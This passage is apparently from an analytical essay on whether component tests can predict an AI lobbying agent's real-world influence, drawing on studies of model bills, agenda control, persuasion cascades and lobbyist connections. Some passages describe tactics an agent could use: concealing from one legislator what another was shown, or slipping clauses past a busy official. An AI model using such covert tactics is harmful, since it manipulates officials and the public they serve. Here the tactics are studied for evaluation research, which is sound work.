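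Some legislators adopt model bills without knowing it. Thomas Murt, a state representative in Pennsylvania, had sponsored or co-sponsored 72 copied bills, 13 of which became law. He told reporters that he couldn't have known where they came from, because colleagues ask for co-sponsors with a short memo that leaves out the bill's text. The quality of the drafting can hardly have influenced him. Of the more than 50 sponsors USA Today interviewed, 20 didn't know the source of their bill or claimed to have written at least part of it.

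If legislators use model bills because they lack time to write their own, AI could make those bills less valuable. A part-time legislator can now get a draft from a chatbot for free, and so can the landlords. As AI models improve, the insurers' agent might write better drafts but gain less from them. ALEC would still have its contacts, and Hertel-Fernandez told the investigation that these are as necessary as the text.

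### Bad clauses that last

A clause can last even if it isn't good. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (Gulati and Scott, 2013) studies the *pari passu* clause in government bonds, which promises that a debt will rank equally with the borrower's other debts. The hedge fund Elliott Associates bought Peruvian debt and refused to join a restructuring. In 2000 a Brussels court interpreted the clause in an unexpected way and stopped Peru from paying the creditors who had joined unless it also paid Elliott, and Peru settled.

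Lawyers for other governments now knew the clause was dangerous, yet the great majority of government bonds issued in the following years kept it, with almost no attempt to make it clearer. Gulati and Scott interviewed lawyers who worked on these bonds, and many could not explain what the clause was for. Law firms tend to start from the documents of the last deal, and a lawyer who changes a standard clause has to explain the change to nervous investors. A better clause would have made every government safer, but no single lawyer had much reason to be the first to change it.

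The insurers could benefit from the same inertia. Once the thirty-day definition is in every insurer's standard policy, agents have learned it and courts have ruled on it, changing it is a nuisance even for people who dislike it. A badly worded definition would deserve a low score on a rubric, but that score would be a poor predictor of how long the definition lasts.

### Robert Moses and the statutes he wrote

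Robert Moses is the best-known example of someone who gained power through legal drafting. He never won an election, but from 1924 to 1968 he held offices that built New York's parks, bridges and expressways. In *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro (1974) attributes much of Moses's power to his skill with statutes.

In 1924 Moses, an aide to Governor Al Smith, drafted the act that created the Long Island State Park Commission. Smith then made him its president. According to Caro, two details gave the post unusual power. The commission could acquire land by "appropriation", which most legislators would have taken to mean spending public money, but an older conservation law used the word for a procedure that let the state seize land first and settle the price afterwards. The president also had a six-year term, while governors served two years.

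At this stage, the effect of the drafting is hard to separate from the effect of Smith's support. Smith backed the bill, signed it and gave Moses the job, and when rich landowners protested against a seizure, he took Moses's side. The landowners sued, and the case dragged on for years, so the clause didn't settle the matter by itself. One careful reader might have been enough to stop the bill, but Caro describes an assemblyman introducing it without grasping what it allowed, and legislators passing it without debate.

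The effect of the text without Smith is easier to see after Franklin Roosevelt became governor in 1929. Roosevelt disliked Moses and replaced him as secretary of state, but left him in charge of the parks. One would expect this if the six-year term protected Moses. But Moses also opened Jones Beach that summer, to great acclaim, and dismissing him would have hurt any governor politically.

Moses's work on the Triborough Bridge Authority is stronger evidence for the power of drafting. Under its original statute, the authority would close once its tolls had paid off its bonds. Amendments that Moses drafted in the 1930s let it issue new bonds to replace the old ones, so it never had to close. He also had the authority's powers written into its bond contracts, which the Constitution protected against later legislatures. A friendly governor could not have given him this protection, because it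 bound later governors too. Toll revenue also mattered, because investors would not have bought the bonds if the bridge had lost money.

This protection ended in 1968, when Governor Nelson Rockefeller merged the authority into a new transport agency. The bondholders' trustee, Chase Manhattan Bank, challenged the merger in court and seemed to have a strong case. But the bank's president was the governor's brother David, and the bank settled. The contracts were still well drafted, but they protected Moses only if someone chose to enforce them.

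Later historians think Caro overstated how much depended on Moses. Kenneth Jackson argues in *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007), which he edited with Hilary Ballon, that other American cities built expressways and cleared slums in the same decades without Moses. Joel Schwartz's *The New York Approach* (1993) emphasises how many reformers, businesses and institutions wanted the same projects. In Dahl's terms, these historians put p2 higher than Caro does, because they think much of the building would have happened anyway. The dispute is mainly about what Moses changed in New York. Even if these historians are right, he could have owed his long tenure to his statutes.

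### Laws that ChatGPT wrote

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a law to stop the water department charging residents to replace stolen meters. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the council approved the bill unanimously and the mayor signed it before Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He had picked a boring subject so that the bill would pass, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. He told the Associated Press, in an article on Fox News, that the council would not have voted on the bill if he had disclosed ChatGPT's role earlier.

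Rosário held the council seat, chose the subject and kept ChatGPT's role secret. ChatGPT saved his staff several days of work and added a clause he hadn't thought of, which exempts owners from paying the water bill if the department fails to replace a stolen meter within thirty days. He didn't know where the thirty-day limit came from, and the council passed the clause with the rest of the proposal.

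A more recent case is much better documented, because a journalist used a public records request to obtain 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, Spell gave a free version of the chatbot another county's draft rules for data centres and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. He had a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 on 9 March, after one member praised it as "really good work".

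Kingsland's ordinance lasted 63 days before the council repealed it 4–0 on 11 May. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* reports that it referred to a heavy industrial zone that the city apparently doesn't have. The ordinance also let the city manager approve alternatives to the required cooling system, a power the city normally gives to its council or planning commission. A local environmental group then pointed out that the council had not held the public hearing that state law requires for zoning decisions, though Spell disputed that one was needed. In a notice quoted in News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), the city said that the ordinance needed more work, and left open whether further procedural steps "could have or should have been taken" before adoption.

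A grader with only the brief and the draft would probably have rated the document highly, as the council member did. To spot the missing zone, the grader would also have needed Kingsland's code, which an evaluator could include among the reference documents. No rubric for grading the text could have revealed the missing hearing, because the city had to hold the hearing after the drafting.

Kingsland might well have passed similar rules for data centres without ChatGPT, because Spell wanted them and had another county's draft. The AI's influence is clearer in individual clauses. In October 2025 ChatGPT wrote a water ordinance from a one-sentence request, then a schedule of fees, and the council approved both almost word for word. The city's water superintendent later said that he didn't recognise the $50 inspection fee and that a $25 annual charge should have been a one-off. Nobody seems to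 have planned these changes, including the model. An agent working for the insurers could add such clauses on purpose, and its best chance would be with an official as busy as Spell.

AI-drafted text has a harder time getting past specialist drafters. In the US House of Representatives, the Office of Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into bills. An adviser told Politico, as reported by The Next Web, that the office spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would spend writing them from scratch. A former head of the office said that AI struggles to tell whether money should be provided as a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. These are the views of people close to the office rather than measurements, and the office's head has told Congress that outside text often takes longer to review whether a human or a computer wrote it. Politico had found no bill written entirely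 by AI that had been put to a vote in either chamber.

Even bills drafted by experts are usually not introduced. In the two-year Congress that ended in January 2025, the office prepared 30,494 bills, while members introduced 10,564. At least 65% of the office's drafts were therefore not introduced, although some may have been earlier versions of bills that were.

An insurance department probably has a lawyer who would notice a vacancy definition that contradicts the rest of the code, and it may soon have an AI as well. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that Virginia's governor ordered all state agencies to use an AI product that scans their regulations for rules to cut or simplify. The product can also propose new regulatory text. If the deputy commissioner can get a competent definition from her own software, she doesn't need the insurers' draft,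 and their agent will have to give her another reason to choose thirty days.

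## Order and timing

In many US states, a legislative committee reviews an agency's new rules before they take effect. Suppose the insurers' campaign reaches a committee of three members, who have to choose between three versions of the vacancy rule:

- A: thirty days, with no notice to owners
- B: thirty days, with thirty days' written notice
- C: the existing sixty days

Member 1 sides with the insurers and ranks A over B over C. Member 2 likes the compromise but would rather keep the old rule than shorten it without notice, so she ranks B over C over A. Member 3 wants no change, but if the threshold has to fall, he doesn't want the department to spend money policing a notice requirement, so he ranks C over A over B.

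The committee votes on two options, and the winner then faces the third. A beats B by two votes to one (members 1 and 3), B beats C (members 1 and 2), and C beats A (members 2 and 3). No option beats both of the others, so the result depends on the order of the votes.

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

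Whichever option stays out of the first vote wins. No member changed their mind, heard a better argument or read a better draft. The insurers' agent would have the same scores for persuasion, bargaining and drafting in all three rows, so influence can't be broken down into those scores when the outcome depends on the order of votes.

These members vote sincerely, meaning that they choose the option they prefer in each vote. Members who look ahead would see, in the first row, that A would lose to C in the second vote and that B would beat C, so the first vote is in effect a choice between C and B. Member 1 therefore votes for B instead of A, and B becomes the rule. The same reasoning produces C in the second row and A in the third. Order still decides the outcome, but insurers who want A need the second agenda if members vote sincerely and the third if they look ahead.

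### How far control of the agenda goes

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that such cycles are extremely common when policies differ on at least two dimensions, such as a threshold and a notice period. The theorem treats each policy as a point on a map and assumes that voters prefer points closer to their own favourite. A chain of majority votes then leads from any point to any other, unless one policy can survive a vote against every other, which almost never happens. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to other kinds of preferences. Someone who controls the agenda could therefore lead a legislature to any policy, even one that every member likes less than the one they started with.

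Real agenda-setters have much less power than this. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) points out that the theorem requires the agenda-setter to know every voter's preferences and voters to switch to a new proposal even when they barely prefer it. The theorem also lets the agenda-setter introduce the existing policy at the start. Parliamentary procedure in Britain and the United States normally puts the existing policy in the last vote, so a new policy has to beat it directly. For the vacancy rule, this leaves only the first row of the table. The insurers can get B if the members look ahead, but they cannot get A under any agenda, because A loses to the existing rule.

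Feld and colleagues also calculate how many successive votes an agenda-setter would need to move a policy. They consider every line that divides the map so that no more than half of the voters' favourite points lie on either side. The smallest circle that touches all of these lines is called the yolk, and its centre is roughly the centre of opinion. A single vote can move policy further from that centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the radius is 1, moving a policy from 2 to 12 units from the centre takes at least five votes, and the proposals would have to jump back and forth across the map. Moving a policy closer to the centre never takes more than two votes. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most legislatures, so controlling the order of votes should help far more with a moderate proposal than with an extreme one.

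The chair, not the agent, sets the committee's agenda, so the agent has to decide whom to approach first and win people over before anyone votes.

### Whom to convince first

Starting with the most enthusiastic supporter is often a mistake in the mathematical model of group persuasion that Caillaud and Tirole built in *Consensus Building* (2007).

In the simplest version, two members must both approve a proposal. Each gains G if it turns out to suit her and loses L if it doesn't. She starts with a belief p, the probability that it will suit her, and can find out for certain by studying the sponsor's evidence, at a cost of c in time and effort. Her behaviour depends on three thresholds:

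- Below c/G, she rejects the proposal and won't study the evidence.
- Between c/G and L/(G + L), she rejects the proposal unless she studies the evidence and likes what she finds.
- Between L/(G + L) and 1 − c/L, she would approve without studying the evidence but will study it if she gets the chance.
- Above 1 − c/L, she approves without studying it, even if the sponsor hands it to her.

If G and L are both 1 and c is 0.2, the thresholds are 20%, 50% and 80%. Suppose one legislator starts with a 60% belief that the rule suits her and another starts with 40%, and any rule that suits the second would also suit the first. If the agent takes its evidence to the first legislator, there is a 60% chance that she finds the rule suits her and approves it. The second legislator, knowing that her colleague has checked, can then rule out the cases where the rule suits neither of them, so her belief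 rises from 40% to 0.4/0.6, or 67%. That is above 50%, so she approves without reading the evidence. The chance of success is therefore 60%, compared with 40% if the agent starts with the second legislator.

Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. It works only if the second member learns something from the first member's approval, as the table shows for other starting beliefs.

| First member's belief | Second member's belief | Sponsor's best approach | Chance of success |
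|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Give the first member the evidence | 60% |
| 90% | 40% | Give the second member the evidence | 40% |
| 60% | 15% | None works | 0% |
| 25% | 15% | Give the first member the evidence | 25% |

A first member who starts at 90% is keen enough to approve without checking, so her colleague learns nothing from her support. Making an ally more enthusiastic therefore reduces the chance of success from 60% to 40%. In the last two rows, the second member is too hostile to read anything. Approval from a colleague who started at 60% would raise the second member's belief only to 25%, but approval from one who started at 25% would raise it to 60%. The agent therefore does better when both members start out opposed than when only the second does.

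The model also shows that a sponsor can benefit from hiding from one legislator whether the other has seen the evidence. In the 60%–40% case, the sponsor could secretly give the first legislator the evidence only half the time, and otherwise ask both to approve without it. If the second legislator knows these odds but not what happened this time, she is just barely willing to approve, and the chance of success rises to 80%. *Consensus building* (2007), the working-paper version, warns that this fails if the legislators tell each other what the sponsor asked them to do.

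In larger committees, the sponsor should often start with someone other than the deciding voter. If the members' interests line up as they do in the example, the sponsor should first approach the friendliest member whose approval would still sway the deciding voter. If their interests are unrelated, one member's approval gives the others no information, so no cascade is possible. Order also doesn't affect the chance of success if every member needs to study the evidence. Caillaud and Tirole leave competing sponsors to future research, which matters for the insurers because the landlords could take their own evidence to whichever member the agent skipped.

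James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar at Harvard Business School, drew similar advice from practical cases. In *Sequencing to Build Coalitions* (1996), he recommends mapping backwards. A negotiator starts with the person whose agreement is hardest to get, asks whom that person listens to, then asks whom those people listen to, and so on until the chain reaches someone willing to talk now. One of his cases is the Gulf War. The United States won the UN Security Council's approval for force in November 1990 and only then asked Congress, where the Senate agreed by 52 votes to 47. The vote was close enough that Congress might well have refused if the administration had gone there first. The administration also avoided publicly recruiting Israel, its closest ally in the region, because that would have made it harder for Arab governments to join. This account of why the order mattered is plausible,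 but it rests on one case and can't be tested by rerunning events in a different order.

Order could matter more than skill. Suppose the committee's chair will eventually back the insurers' draft. If the agent circulates the draft before she backs it, the draft succeeds with probability 0.2, because members criticise it in public and then find it awkward to change sides. If the agent circulates it afterwards, the probability is 0.6. An agent skilled enough to double the chance of success for an early draft would reach only 0.4, and would still do worse than an ordinary agent that waited.

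Waiting is riskier if the chair might never back the draft. Let w be the probability that she backs it in time, and suppose the draft fails if she doesn't. The agent that waits then succeeds with probability 0.6w, which exceeds 0.2 only if w is above one third. To decide whether to wait, the agent has to predict what the chair will do, and none of the three component tests would measure whether it can.

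### Windows that open and paths that close

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the classic account of how long an advocate may have to wait. After interviewing people who worked on US health and transport policy, Kingdon described three mostly independent streams: the problems that worry officials, the proposals that specialists are developing, and political events such as elections and changes in public mood. A policy window is a short period in which an institution is open to a change it would normally ignore. It opens when a new problem or a political event makes officials look for a proposal, and advocates then have to connect all three streams before officials turn to other issues.

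For example, in 1970 the Nixon administration wanted a way to control health costs, and Paul Ellwood, a doctor, had a plan for prepaid health organisations ready. Congress passed a law to support these organisations in 1973. The insurers might get a similar chance if burst pipes flooded hundreds of empty homes in the same winter that a new commissioner took office. They would need to have the thirty-day draft ready by then, but preparing it would not create the opportunity.

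Some opportunities are scheduled, such as annual budgets and votes to renew laws that would otherwise expire. An agent can prepare for these, much as Robert Moses could make use of having an ally as governor. Other opportunities depend on accidents, scandals and resignations.

Acting early has a separate advantage, which Paul Pierson explains in *Politics in Time* (2004). Many political processes have increasing returns, meaning that each step in one direction makes the next more likely to go the same way. A standard illustration is an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the expected final share of red is 67%, and if it is black, 33%. If the colours are level after a hundred draws, the next draw changes the expected final share by only about half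 a percentage point.

Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this. People invest in adapting to a law, the law binds even those who dislike it, and the winners can use their new authority to win again. It is also hard to tell whether a policy is working, so mistakes can last. Suppose in month two the department lets insurers use electricity readings to prove a home is vacant. Insurers buy software for this, and landlords install meters that qualify. By month twenty, a proposal to use inspections instead would annoy both groups, however well the agent argued for it. A component test can't detect this effect of timing, because every episode starts from the same position.

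### What happened to 98 lobbying issues

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) provide the best evidence on how often advocates change policy and how long it takes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and US government officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed 98 issues for about four years. To avoid studying only famous issues, they sampled lobbyists from disclosure reports and asked each one which issue they had worked on most recently.

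| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

After four years, policy had stayed the same on 59% of the issues and changed on the other 40. An evaluator who stopped after two years would have missed ten of those changes. Lobbying on 62 of the issues had begun before the first two-year period and continued after it, so even four years captured only part of most campaigns.

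Resources predicted success very poorly. The researchers grouped the advocates into 214 sides, each containing everyone who wanted the same outcome, and built an index from ten measures of each side's resources, including lobbyists, spending and campaign contributions. The index's correlation with success was only 0.08 after both two and four years. On individual measures, the side with more resources won 45% to 56% of the time, about what chance would produce.

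Money may still matter. Rich groups often work alongside poor ones and attract rich opponents, and only 19 issues had a large imbalance. Defenders of existing policy won six of the seven issues where they had the advantage. Advocates of change won five of the twelve where they had it, close to the rate for all issues. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that total spending cancels out, but that the positions of a few entrenched groups still affect which policies the government adopts. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that existing policy already reflects wealthy groups' past victories.

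They did not measure skill at persuasion, bargaining or drafting, so their results can't show that skill is unimportant. But hired lobbyists presumably have some skill, and having more lobbyists helped a side only a little. If both sides can rent equally good AI agents, the agents' skills may similarly give neither side an advantage.

The position of the president's administration mattered more. After allowing for the other factors in their model, the researchers estimated that a typical challenger had a 24% chance of winning at least a modest change within two years if the administration wasn't defending existing policy, and a 6% chance if it was. The timing of an election can matter a great deal. For example, unions had campaigned for years for rules to protect workers from physical strain. The Clinton administration finally issued them after the November 2000 election, and the Republican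 Congress revoked them soon after George W. Bush took office, before they took effect.

Success was also harder to predict over longer periods. Baumgartner and colleagues used seven factors, including resources, government allies and opposition, to predict how well challengers would do. A measure of the model's fit, which is zero if the factors don't help, fell from 0.11 after two years to 0.04 after four. In the equivalent model for defenders, it fell from 0.29 to 0.16. The factors were not test scores, but component tests validated over two years may also predict less well over four.

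Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that "simple additive models of policy change are likely always to come up short". They argue that many independent forces would mostly produce small changes, whereas 27 of the 40 changes were significant. They think this happens because officials watch one another, and once enough of them expect a change, the rest join in, much as in a persuasion cascade. The argument is plausible, but forces that simply add up could produce the same pattern if nothing happens until their total crosses a threshold. For example, a bill that is one vote short changes nothing, while one more vote might change the whole law.

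The study may also understate how often the insurers would succeed. It covers national policy, and the researchers say it probably undercounts issues that only an agency handles. Fewer people can block a change at a state insurance department than in Congress.

### Whether timing can have its own test

A defender of component tests could accept all this and reply that timing is a fourth skill, which evaluators could test in minutes and add to the other three.

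Forecasting is the easiest part to test. An evaluator could give an agent the public record on 200 state rules and ask for the probability that each department will reopen its rule within a year. The agent might finish in an hour, but the evaluator would have to wait a year to mark the answers or use past cases too recent for the model to have seen in training. The test would probably be useful, because agents that can tell a 10% chance from a 60% chance will waste fewer drafts. It might be less useful for finding scheduled windows. Kingdon considered scheduled windows an important part of Congress's agenda, but Baumgartner and colleagues found that they made up a fairly small part of what lobbyists worked on.

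Evaluators could also test sequencing by giving the agent a list of legislators, with their starting beliefs and shared interests, and asking whom to approach first. Caillaud and Tirole's model provides a correct answer. A good agent should skip the 90% supporter, so one that always starts with its strongest supporter would lose marks. However, the test gives the agent information that a real lobbyist might take a year to collect.

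A more realistic test would use a recorded case, with the agent reading the history of an actual campaign up to month eight and choosing the next move. But the record contains only the moves people made. If the lobbyist circulated the draft in March and lost, nobody knows whether June would have been better, so a grader has to rely on expert opinion. The agent can also infer from the question that month eight matters, whereas in a real campaign it would have to pick that month out of twenty-four unprompted. Evaluators could reduce this problem by also asking about months when the right answer was to do nothing.

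These tests all measure foresight, but waiting requires the agent to keep doing several things for a long time. It has to update the draft whenever the insurance code changes, stay in touch with officials without annoying them, and persuade its client to keep paying for a campaign with no results. An agent might correctly say in a test that it should hold the draft for fourteen months, then in practice send it in month five because the client was getting impatient. An hour-long episode can check whether the agent knows it should wait, but not whether it would keep to that plan for fourteen months.

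Luck isn't a property of the agent at all, yet it limits how well any test can predict success. Suppose there is a 1 in 36 chance each month that a window opens, so the average wait is three years. The chance of at least one window in a two-year campaign is

1 − (35/36)^24 = 0.49.

Suppose half of all agents are good at using windows and succeed with probability 0.9 if one opens, while the other half succeed with probability 0.5. Without a window, both kinds fail. A timing test that identified every agent correctly would have a predictive validity of 0.44 if a window always opened. With the 49% chance of a window, its validity falls to 0.21 because many good agents never get an opportunity.

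This kind of luck averages out over many campaigns, which supports the case for component tests. Few human lobbying teams could afford to watch all fifty states, but a national association could have its agent do so at little extra cost. If each state has a 49% chance of a window within two years, the association can expect windows in about 25 states, and an agent that is better at using them should win clearly more often. An association that works in only one state has about an even chance of getting no window in that time.

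## Relationships, access and position

When a policy window opens, the insurers' agent needs someone at the department who will take its call. The old association knows several such people, and the new one knows nobody. How much this matters over two years depends on how fast a skilled agent can build relationships and how long existing ones last.

### A stock that grows and decays

Let R be an agent's stock of relationships, counted as the number of officials and legislators who would return its call. A simple equation for how the stock changes each quarter is

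R next quarter = k × R + s × (1 + g × R).

Here k is the share of relationships that survive the quarter. The rest end because people change jobs or forget the agent. The agent's skill, s, is the number of new contacts it would make in a quarter if it started with none. Existing contacts help it make new ones, for example by introducing it to colleagues, and g measures how much they help.

Suppose k is 0.8, g is 0.1, and each association has an agent with a skill of 1. The old association starts with 20 contacts. In the first quarter it loses 4 and gains 1 × (1 + 2) = 3, which leaves 19. The new association starts with 0 and gains 1. The table continues the calculation and shows what would happen if the new association had a better agent.

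| Association | Agent's skill | Contacts at the start | After 5 quarters | After 10 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 20 | 15.9 | 13.5 |
| New | 1 | 0 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| New | 1.5 | 0 | 6.8 | 12.0 |
| New | 2 | 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

If the two associations' agents are equally skilled, the gap shrinks from 20 contacts to 7 over ten quarters, but the old association still has about twice as many contacts as the new one. An agent with 50% more skill doesn't quite close the gap, while one with twice the skill puts the new association ahead, but only in the eighth quarter, when the two-year campaign is ending. If the department decided after five quarters, the new association would need an agent about 2.7 times as skilled to draw level by then.

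In this model the more skilled agent always catches up eventually, so a perfect test of s would predict the winner of a long enough contest. To predict the winner of a shorter one, the evaluator also has to know R. Each quarter, the gap between two equally skilled agents is multiplied by k + s × g, which is 0.9 in the example. If g were 0.3, the factor would be 1.1, and the old association's lead would grow from 20 contacts to 52. Early contacts would then matter the way the first balls drawn from Pierson's urn do.

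### Separating contacts from ability

Able lobbyists tend to have more contacts, so comparing well-connected lobbyists with others doesn't show whether contacts or ability made the difference. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, avoided this problem by studying lobbyists who had previously worked for a member of Congress. When the politician leaves office, the lobbyist keeps the same ability but loses a contact in power.

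US lobbying firms must report what each client pays and which lobbyists work for that client. In a 2011 version of the paper, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used these reports to track lobbyists' revenue every six months from 1998 to 2008. They compared former staffers whose politician left office with those whose politicians, from the same party and chamber, stayed. Losing a senator, which happened to 88 lobbyists, reduced revenue by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former staffer. Revenue had shown no clear trend beforehand, and it was still 20% lower three years later. In the example above, less than a third of a gap between equally skilled agents would remain by then, so a Senate contact may be harder to replace than the example assumes.

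Lobbyists lost more revenue when the politician had been more powerful. They lost 36% if their senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% if on the Appropriations Committee. The researchers found no clear effect if the politician had sat on neither of the most powerful money committees in their chamber. Losing a member of the House had no clear effect on average, but lobbyists lost 35% if that member had sat on the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law.

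Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes an early version of the paper in which the drop in revenue also appears in a small group of unexpected departures. This makes it less likely that the drop merely reflects senators and their former staff winding down their careers together. It is harder to separate access to a senator from knowledge of how he thinks, because a former staffer has both and both lose their value when the senator leaves. An AI agent could learn something about a senator's thinking from speeches and votes, but could not gain access that way. The study also measures what clients pay, and Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of what clients get in return. About three quarters of the revenue remained after the senator left, and skill, expertise and other contacts could account for much of it.

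Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, asked whether lobbyists stick to subjects or to people. They used records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008, and counted lobbyists as connected to the politicians whose campaigns they had donated to. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, connected lobbyists tended to take up defence as well. But the effect was small. After allowing for lasting differences between lobbyists and between politicians, connected lobbyists and politicians gained about three more shared subjects per hundred pairs than unconnected ones.

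Donations are a noisy sign of a relationship. Of 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, only 39% had donated to those relatives. Former staff who had not donated to their old boss also shared fewer subjects with him than those who had. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that some of these connections may have lapsed, which would fit the idea that relationships weaken unless people maintain them.

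Expertise mattered too. Among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, experts were more likely than others to belong to the opposing party, as one would expect if politicians listen to opponents who know the subject. Both experts and well-connected lobbyists earned more than their colleagues, but the premium for connections was more consistent. Bertrand and colleagues had called it "considerably larger" in their 2011 working paper, so it is less certain how large the premium is than that it exists. Lobbyists associated with a party earned more when that party was in power. When a subject became busy, its specialists earned no more, because other lobbyists moved into it.

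This suggests that expertise is easier to replace than contacts, and AI will probably make replacing it even easier. However, fees reflect scarcity rather than effectiveness. If every lobbyist had an excellent legal drafter, clients would stop paying extra for drafting, even though a bad draft could still cause a proposal to fail.

### Who gets the meeting

An experiment published in 2016 shows how much getting a meeting can depend on who would attend, though defenders of component tests may see it as persuasion by email. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* describes the experiment, run with CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 congressional offices of one party to ask for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen of the group's members, all of whom had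 given money to political campaigns. A random third of the emails called these members "local campaign donors", and the rest called them "local constituents". The group's staff followed a script for all later messages so that nothing else would differ.

| Who agreed to meet the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
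| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

The donor label had no clear effect on whether the group got a meeting, but it greatly improved the chance of meeting someone important. An evaluator scoring only the argument in the two emails would have rated them the same. A group described only as constituents would have to be about five times as persuasive in meetings with the most senior people to get the same expected result. An agent can learn to mention donors, but it can do so honestly only if its client has some.

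The percentages in the first row are based on only 8 meetings out of 64 and 3 out of 127. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is very uncertain. Kalla and Broockman can't tell why the label worked. The offices may have hoped for money, or they may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. The experiment also doesn't show that the meetings changed policy. Only nine legislators later cosponsored the bill, in equal proportions from the two groups.

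In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran a similar test with local governments in five US states and found no evidence that donors did better. They used requests for public records, which officials normally have a legal duty to answer. Officials have no duty to meet a lobbyist, so donors may have an advantage only where officials can choose whom to see. If so, the insurers' agent would need less standing to submit a public comment on the vacancy rule than to get a half-hour meeting with the deputy commissioner.

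### The position of the Medici

A person's contacts are also more useful when they don't know each other. The classic case is in John Padgett and Christopher Ansell's *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici* (1993), which examines how the Medici came to dominate Florence in 1434. Padgett and Ansell used historians' records to map marriages, business partnerships, loans and other ties among the city's elite families.

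The Medici's main rivals, a group of old families that included the Albizzi, had married into one another's families for decades. The Medici married into prestigious families from other neighbourhoods and did business with newer families from their own, but these supporters had few ties to one another. In 1433 the rivals had Cosimo de' Medici exiled. When a city government friendlier to the Medici took office a year later, Rinaldo degli Albizzi called his allies to arms, but too many hesitated, and Cosimo returned. Padgett and Ansell argue that the rivals had many leaders with conflicting loyalties, while the Medici's supporters could act together only through the Medici.

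Counting contacts would miss most of this. In a widely used extract from the data, the Medici had marriage ties to six other leading families and the wealthier Strozzi had ties to four. Matthew Jackson's textbook *Social and Economic Networks* (2008) measures how often a family lies on the shortest path between two others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Medici score 0.52 and the Strozzi 0.10. If a person has six contacts with no other link to one another, 15 pairs of contacts can deal only through that person, whereas no pair has to if all six know each other.

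The insurers' agent would have a small version of this position if the landlords and the department communicated only through it, because it could decide which offers to pass on and when. But the landlords could end that advantage with one email to the deputy commissioner, whereas a Florentine family couldn't arrange new marriages so quickly.

Padgett and Ansell doubt that Cosimo designed his network. They trace much of it to earlier political conflicts and to the marriage choices of families that had shut the Medici out. Cosimo's bank and his habit of keeping his aims vague helped him use his position, so a poorer or less able man in the same position might have wasted it. This is a single case, so nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed. But a test of Cosimo's negotiating skill in 1420 would have revealed little about the pattern of marriages around him.

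### Whether building relationships is a skill

People seem to differ in how well they build such positions. In 2005 Gerald Ferris and colleagues published the political skill inventory, a questionnaire of 18 statements about behaviour at work. It covers reading other people, influencing them, networking and appearing sincere. In a 2015 meta-analysis, *Political Skill and Work Outcomes*, Timothy Munyon and colleagues found that people with higher scores tended to be more productive and to have better reputations and more successful careers. The scores also helped predict task performance after allowing for personality and general mental ability.

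If that is right, evaluators could add relationship-building to their list of component tests and use the score as an estimate of s. But people usually rate their own political skill on the inventory, and those who think well of themselves may report both great skill and a successful career. If a quarter of the variation in each rating came from this shared tendency, the two ratings would correlate at 0.25 even if political skill had no effect on careers. Many researchers ask supervisors to rate performance instead, but a politically skilled employee may be especially good at impressing a supervisor.

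The inventory also mixes skill with its results. One networking statement is about knowing many important people at work and being well connected. In the stock model, that is R rather than s. Someone who inherited a family firm's contacts could truthfully agree with the statement without having made any of those contacts. The inventory may therefore predict success partly because it records who already had a good position.

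A self-report questionnaire would be even less useful for an AI agent, because the agent's answers might reflect little more than how people describe themselves in its training data. Evaluators would have to watch the agent build relationships over time.

### A month of conversations with an AI

The UK AI Security Institute has tested something close to this, though with members of the public rather than officials. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions roughly a month later.

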